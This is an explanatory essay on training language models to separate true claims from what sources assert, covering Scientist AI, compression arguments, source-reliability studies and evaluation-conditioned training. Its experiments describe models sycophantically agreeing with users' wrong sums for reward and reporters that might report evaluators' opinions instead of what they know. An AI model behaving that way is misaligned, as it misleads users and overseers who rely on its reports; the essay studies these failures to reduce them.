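Training data usually mixes what is true with what somebody said. A web page that states a fact can look much like one that repeats a rumour, and a label from a careful expert looks the same as one from a hurried contractor. Training a model to predict such data does little to teach it the difference between "this is true" and "someone would say this". Two proposals from 2026 would mark the difference in the data. One would attach a source to nearly every claim in the training text, and the other would attach a description of the evaluator to every training example.

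### Recording who said what

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system called Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero, the organisation where Bengio and several co-authors work, gives an example in its plain-language account, *The Case for Scientist AI*. When asked whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, the Predictor returns 0.05. A language model also produces probabilities, but they describe which words are likely to come next in a text.

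Before training, a separate process sorts the data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven theorems become factual statements. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a certain time and place. For example, the dataset would record only that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. That record is true whether or not the claim is. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" also become communication acts, because neither is a claim that could be true or false.

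The system treats the truth of the claim as a latent variable, one whose value the dataset never gives. For every record of a source asserting X, the system must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. A component called the Explainer proposes others, and the Predictor gives each one a probability. If good explanations make the records easier to predict, training improves those probabilities. The Predictor therefore gets practice at judging whether claims are true, even in fields where people have recorded only opinions. Training it directly on the observed records, without latent variables, would not give it this practice.

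So far this is a design. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting process must achieve but have not completed an algorithm for it. They would also train the Predictor from scratch instead of from a pretrained language model, because their guarantees assume that the Predictor has seen only sorted data. They suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model in this way could give some early evidence.

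### One claim, three sources

Suppose X is the claim that a certain drug lowers blood pressure, and the Predictor initially gives X a probability of 0.2. Three sources then comment on X. The numbers in the table are invented and based on the assumption that the sources' comments are independent of one another, given whether X is true.

| Record | Chance of this record if X is true | Chance if X is false | Probability of X afterwards |
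|---|---|---|---|
| A medical journal asserted X | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| The manufacturer asserted X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| A regulator denied X | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.23 |

The journal's article is six times as likely if X is true as if X is false, so it raises the odds of X from 1:4 to 3:2. The manufacturer would probably praise its own drug either way, so its statement leaves the odds at 3:2. The regulator's denial is five times as likely if X is false, so it lowers them to 3:10.

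Two of the three sources asserted X, but the Predictor now rates it as probably false. The same Predictor should give a probability of about 0.9 that the manufacturer will assert X again next year. A reporter that does not distinguish what is true from what people say cannot give both answers.

The result depends mostly on the middle columns, which nobody supplies, so the Predictor has to learn how reliable each source is from the rest of the data. It cannot learn this from assertions alone. If we swap the two columns and start from a probability of 0.8, every record is as likely as before, but X ends at 0.77. Contrast-consistent search had the same difficulty, because its loss did not determine which end of a direction meant "true". Here the factual records can resolve this ambiguity. If measurements have confirmed most of the journal's earlier claims, the journal cannot be a source that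 usually gets things backwards.

### Why a shared fact might explain the data best

Bengio and colleagues expect the model to favor explanations based on facts, because facts compress the data. Suppose ten sources comment on a yes-or-no claim, and each is right 90% of the time. Recording their answers as ten unrelated coin tosses takes 10 bits. Recording the truth first takes 1 bit, and each source's answer then takes 0.47 bits on average, for a total of 5.7 bits. The saving grows with the number of sources and the number of contexts, because one fact about a chemical compound can help explain a research article, a safety warning and a customer complaint.

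This argument depends on two assumptions. One, which Bengio and colleagues call factual latent dominance (Assumption 4.10), is that with enough data, facts about the world will typically be central to the causal models that best explain the data. They reason that the world usually causes people's beliefs, which cause what people say. Facts also constrain each other, whereas accurate records of what two people said can both be true even if the two people contradict each other.

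The other assumption is that the Predictor will learn what statements mean, at least well enough that, with sufficient data and computation, it won't confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data justify this (Assumption 4.11). Bengio and colleagues point out that the same words describe a fact and the content of a claim about it, so using a single representation for both saves space. That representation also has to fit paraphrases, translations, logical consequences and measurements. An odd hidden meaning for "X is true" would probably not fit them all, and the Predictor would need extra bits to correct the mismatches.

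Bengio and colleagues treat both assumptions as premises that developers should test in any real system. They suggest reading the Explainer's proposed explanations and asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said. Developers could also check whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and test the Predictor on subjects where its training data consisted almost entirely of communication acts.

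An experiment on ordinary language-model training gives some reason to be cautious about compression. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the experiment, while in another, for each type of problem, a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions.

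A model that only copies the frequencies in its data can still give the correct solution more probability than any single error. This happens if, for example, it gives half its probability to the correct solution and spreads the rest evenly over twelve possible errors. Krestnikov therefore divided the probability of the correct solution by the total probability of that solution and every possible wrong one. On this measure, the model in the example scores 50%.

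A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% against random errors, and smaller models showed no preference for the truth on this data. The score fell to 48.8% against a consistent false rule, so the model had no preference for the truth in that case. The result was similar with text from Wikipedia. When half the training paragraphs had every "France" changed to "Japan", every "Paris" to "Tokyo" and so on, models favoured the original version of new paragraphs slightly less than half the time.

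Krestnikov set out to show that models filter out falsehoods that take more bits to describe, but withdrew this claim after better measurements. False rules with 1, 4, 16 and 64 stored constants gave scores of 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so models did not favour the truth more when the false rule was longer. The score for the simplest rule is also an unexplained exception to the finding that models don't filter out consistent errors. Whether the model could predict which error would appear did matter. In models with between 418 million and 3 billion parameters, the correct answer scored about 55% against unpredictable errors and about 44% when one visible digit determined the error. Some of that drop may reflect lower confidence in the correct answer rather than a shift towards the false one.

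These models had no latent variables and no records marked as fact, so the experiment doesn't test Scientist AI directly. But it shows how the compression argument could fail. A shared falsehood can explain many assertions as compactly as a shared fact, unless something outside the assertions contradicts it.

### Could "true" come to mean "informed people would say so"?

A variable for common opinion would predict the ten sources in the compression example just as well as a variable for the truth. When informed people share a mistake, common opinion predicts what they say much better than the truth does. Suppose nine of the ten sources repeat the mistake. A model that assigns each source a 90% chance of matching the truth needs 30 bits to record their answers, while one that assigns each a 90% chance of matching common opinion needs 4.7 bits.

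A good causal model would include both truth and opinion as variables, with the truth influencing opinion and opinion influencing what people say. If shared mistakes affect one claim in fifty, marking a claim as one of them takes about 5.6 bits, far fewer than the 25 bits lost by ignoring them. The compression argument doesn't settle which of the two variables the words "X is true" refer to, because the model contains both in either case.

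The factual records help because a measurement can contradict common opinion, and a Predictor that took "true" to mean "most people say so" would get those records wrong. But informed people change their minds when they learn of a measurement, so "People who had seen every measurement in the dataset would say X" fits the factual records as well as "X is true" does. The two readings differ only on the questions for which developers most need an honest reporter, those where nobody has made the measurement and informed people would draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence they have.

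The sorting process could make this worse. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. Both are true, but neither is a single instrument reading, so somebody has to decide when such a claim has enough support to count as a fact. If that depends on whether experts accept the claim, the Predictor will learn from the factual records themselves that "true" means "accepted by experts". Bengio and colleagues try to limit this by treating published scientific theories as communication acts, so that the Predictor doesn't have to treat the consensus as true.

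Their training objective is meant to constrain the Predictor's answers even on queries that nobody ever resolves, which scores on labels cannot do. They require it to reach zero only when the Predictor's answer to every query equals the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the prior and the whole dataset. If developers could build and fully minimise such an objective, two Predictors with zero loss would agree on every query. But the posterior for a latent variable depends on what that variable represents. If the words "X is true" refer to informed opinion about X instead of its truth, the Predictor can match the posterior perfectly and still report the wrong thing. The two reporters would no longer tie on score, but which one training produced would depend on what the query means.

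Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partially mitigates the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The design requires the system to express its reasoning as statements, and the Predictor assigns each statement a probability. An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion should conflict with those probabilities and raise the loss. But they acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, or use deductions in its inner layers that never reach its answers. Their separate argument about whether training is likely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm doesn't depend on fully solving this problem.

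Developers could use historical mistakes to test which meaning the Predictor has learned. They could find claims that most experts got wrong even though the available evidence already pointed to the right answer, remove every record of the correction, and ask the Predictor whether each claim was true. Testing whether its answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations would not be enough, because informed people are mostly consistent across those too.

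### Do models learn which sources to trust?

There has been evidence since 2023 that ordinary training can teach a model to treat sources differently. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. The training data contained definitions of the aliases and, separately, questions and answers about them.

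Each definition began with one of two random strings, which stood in for its source. One string always came with correct definitions, and the other with definitions that contradicted the answers. For example, a correct definition of "xyz" as Cleopatra would fit an answer saying that xyz was a queen. In the second stage, the model saw only new definitions, with no questions to show which were right. It still answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions began with the string that had been reliable before.

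A scheme like Scientist AI needs this kind of transfer, from sources' checked claims to their unchecked ones. The effect was small, first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters, and grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found it in a network trained from scratch and in an image classifier, but they used only toy data. One possible cause is that training moved the weights to a point where a further training step on a reliable definition also improves the answers to related questions. The researchers measured the overlap between the direction of that step and the direction that would improve those answers, and found that it was larger for definitions marked with the reliable string.

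Two of their other results are less encouraging. When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a completely new string than on those with the reliable one, so it may have learned to discount the bad source more than to trust the good one. And when the strings indicated reliability correctly 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions from the usually reliable source more than correct ones from the usually unreliable source. The source's reputation outweighed the training answers, which showed directly which definitions were correct. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could similarly come to trust conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings if enough of its data seemed to support them.

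*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that language models group authors with similar features into personas, and use these to tell true statements from false ones and to predict how an author will behave in new contexts. It reports supporting evidence from language models and a synthetic setting. If this is right, fine-tuning on correct answers could teach a model to answer as a careful, well-informed author would. That would carry over to many new subjects, though such an author wouldn't know the answer to a question that no human has answered.

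Developers have since tried adding sources to pretraining data, mainly to make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put a web address in front of each document, and suggests that models might learn to prioritise useful sources. But model-written topic labels worked almost as well, with an average benchmark score of 56.6 against 56.7 for web addresses, so the benefit may come from grouping similar documents.

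Later results do not settle whether models use web addresses to judge reliability. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), models trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, while document quality scores made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores do help, but adding them to web addresses brings no further benefit. If models were using addresses to judge reliability, one might expect an explicit rating to help more consistently. All three studies measured how quickly models learned, which is only indirect evidence of which sources they believe.

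A more direct test suggests that models are still poor at this. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) ran 670,000 trials on 13 models to see how outside claims change their answers. The models responded more to a source's popularity than to its reliability, though both effects were small, and they did not give more weight to accurate claims than to inaccurate ones. Outside evidence worked best when the model's initial belief was already correct. Simple prompt changes helped somewhat. In terms of the drug example, these models were using the wrong numbers in the middle columns, so a label naming the source would help little without training that teaches them what the label implies.

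### Describing the evaluator

Harris and colleagues, who ran the arithmetic experiment described earlier, apply a similar idea to feedback. In evaluation-conditioned training, each training prompt describes the evaluator that produced the target answer or reward. The model can then learn what kind of answer a certain kind of evaluator prefers, without learning to give that answer to everyone. When developers deploy the model, they describe a better evaluator in the prompt than any described in training.

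The method does not require anyone to correct the flawed feedback. Harris and colleagues argue that it is easier for people to describe accurately how they gave feedback than to give feedback that accurately reflects what they want. They admit that the descriptions will also contain errors, and that a model may learn from those errors.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,300 political prompts with slanted answers. Each answer followed one of four editorial profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. One version of the model was trained with the correct profile in each prompt, a second with no profile, and a third with the profiles shuffled. At test time, the prompt described an unbiased evaluator, a description that had not appeared in training. Another AI model judged whether each version responded equally well to matching requests from opposite political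 sides.

| Model | Even-handed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Slanted answers, no profile | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Slanted answers, random profiles | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Slanted answers, correct profiles | 64.8% | 0.5% |

Training with correct profiles made the model 15 points more even-handed than training without profiles. Random profiles did not help, so the benefit came from the information in the correct profiles and not from the extra text. But the original model, given the same unbiased instruction, was more even-handed than any of the others. Adding correct profiles undid a little under half of the damage from the slanted training. This might be worthwhile when developers need the flawed data for another purpose, such as teaching a new skill, but the experiment didn't test that.

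An unbiased evaluator also lies between the progressive and conservative ones, so the model may have succeeded by blending two styles it had practised. Extrapolating to an evaluator who knows more than all the others is different, because that evaluator does not lie between them. The judge and the training answers also came from closely related Claude models, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as only an indication of the direction of the effect.

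The other experiment, in which a model checks users' sums, is closer to the problem of an evaluator who accepts wrong answers. The prompt stated the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage, and a higher percentage meant a larger reward for agreeing with a wrong answer. Training used values from 33% to 100%, and the test used 0%.

The rate of wrongful agreement was 21.6% with correct descriptions, 47.6% with random ones and 47.9% without any. Accuracy rose from 51.5% without descriptions to 73.8% with correct ones. These accuracies suggest that the rates of wrongful agreement are shares of all answers, including those about correct sums. If so, since about half of the users' sums were wrong, the model without descriptions accepted nearly all of the wrong sums, and the model with correct descriptions accepted a little over two in five.

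Of the nine runs in that average, six learned to adjust their answers to the evaluator, and three remained about as sycophantic as the original model. The experimenters also chose which version of each model to keep by testing it every 50 training steps with suggestibility set to 17%, which was within the range they had held out. A developer with no correct labels for the stricter evaluator could not do this.

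The reward scheme makes the extrapolation easier than it looks. Rejecting a wrong sum earned more than agreeing with it whenever suggestibility was below 67%, so about half of the training examples already rewarded honesty. At 0%, the model only had to continue what it had learned from those examples. The experiment shows that a model can use a description to separate good feedback from bad in the same dataset, but not that it can infer good answers when every evaluator in the dataset rewarded bad ones.

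### When no described evaluator knows the answer

Suppose the owners of the SmartVault collect verdicts from three kinds of evaluator and describe each kind in the training prompts. In a new scene, the thief uses a trick that only the predictor can detect. The model gives a 0.10 probability that the diamond is still there and predicts each evaluator's verdict as follows.

| Evaluator named in the prompt | Chance of accepting "the diamond is there" |
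|---|---|
| Watches the video | 0.95 |
| Also checks the camera's software | 0.94 |
| Also inspects the camera's hardware | 0.90 |

The owners now put a fourth evaluator in the prompt, one who is never wrong. This evaluator accepts "yes" exactly when the diamond is there, so the model should answer 0.10. The method is attractive because a reporter that simulates whichever evaluator the prompt describes becomes honest if the prompt describes someone who knows everything and the model interprets the description that way.

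But no evaluator who is never wrong supplied any of the training labels. A model could also have learned to treat "never wrong" as a name for the most careful evaluator in its data, or for someone slightly better, and answer about 0.90. Both rules fit every label from the other three evaluators. Harris and colleagues also worry that a model may connect descriptions to the real evaluations behind them and discount a description that seems implausible. They think a model would still give such a description some weight, because descriptions are useful evidence about the evaluator throughout training, but they are uncertain and say the problem deserves more attention.

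Using evaluators with different blind spots could make a model more likely to represent what happened separately from anyone's opinion of it. If one evaluator overlooks software tricks and another overlooks hardware tricks, the model can predict both verdicts by working out what happened and then what each evaluator would notice. This applies Bengio and colleagues' compression argument to verdicts instead of assertions. Evaluators who all make the same mistakes would give the model no such reason to separate the event from their opinion of it.

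Experimenters could test whether describing the evaluator is enough by training a model only on judgments from evaluators who all miss a particular trick, then giving it a description of an evaluator who would catch it. They would have to leave out every training example in which someone caught the trick, and choose the final version of the model without looking at the test results. If the model then reported the trick, it would have used its own knowledge to work out what a better evaluator would say. If it gave the answer that all its evaluators had accepted, the description would not have helped.
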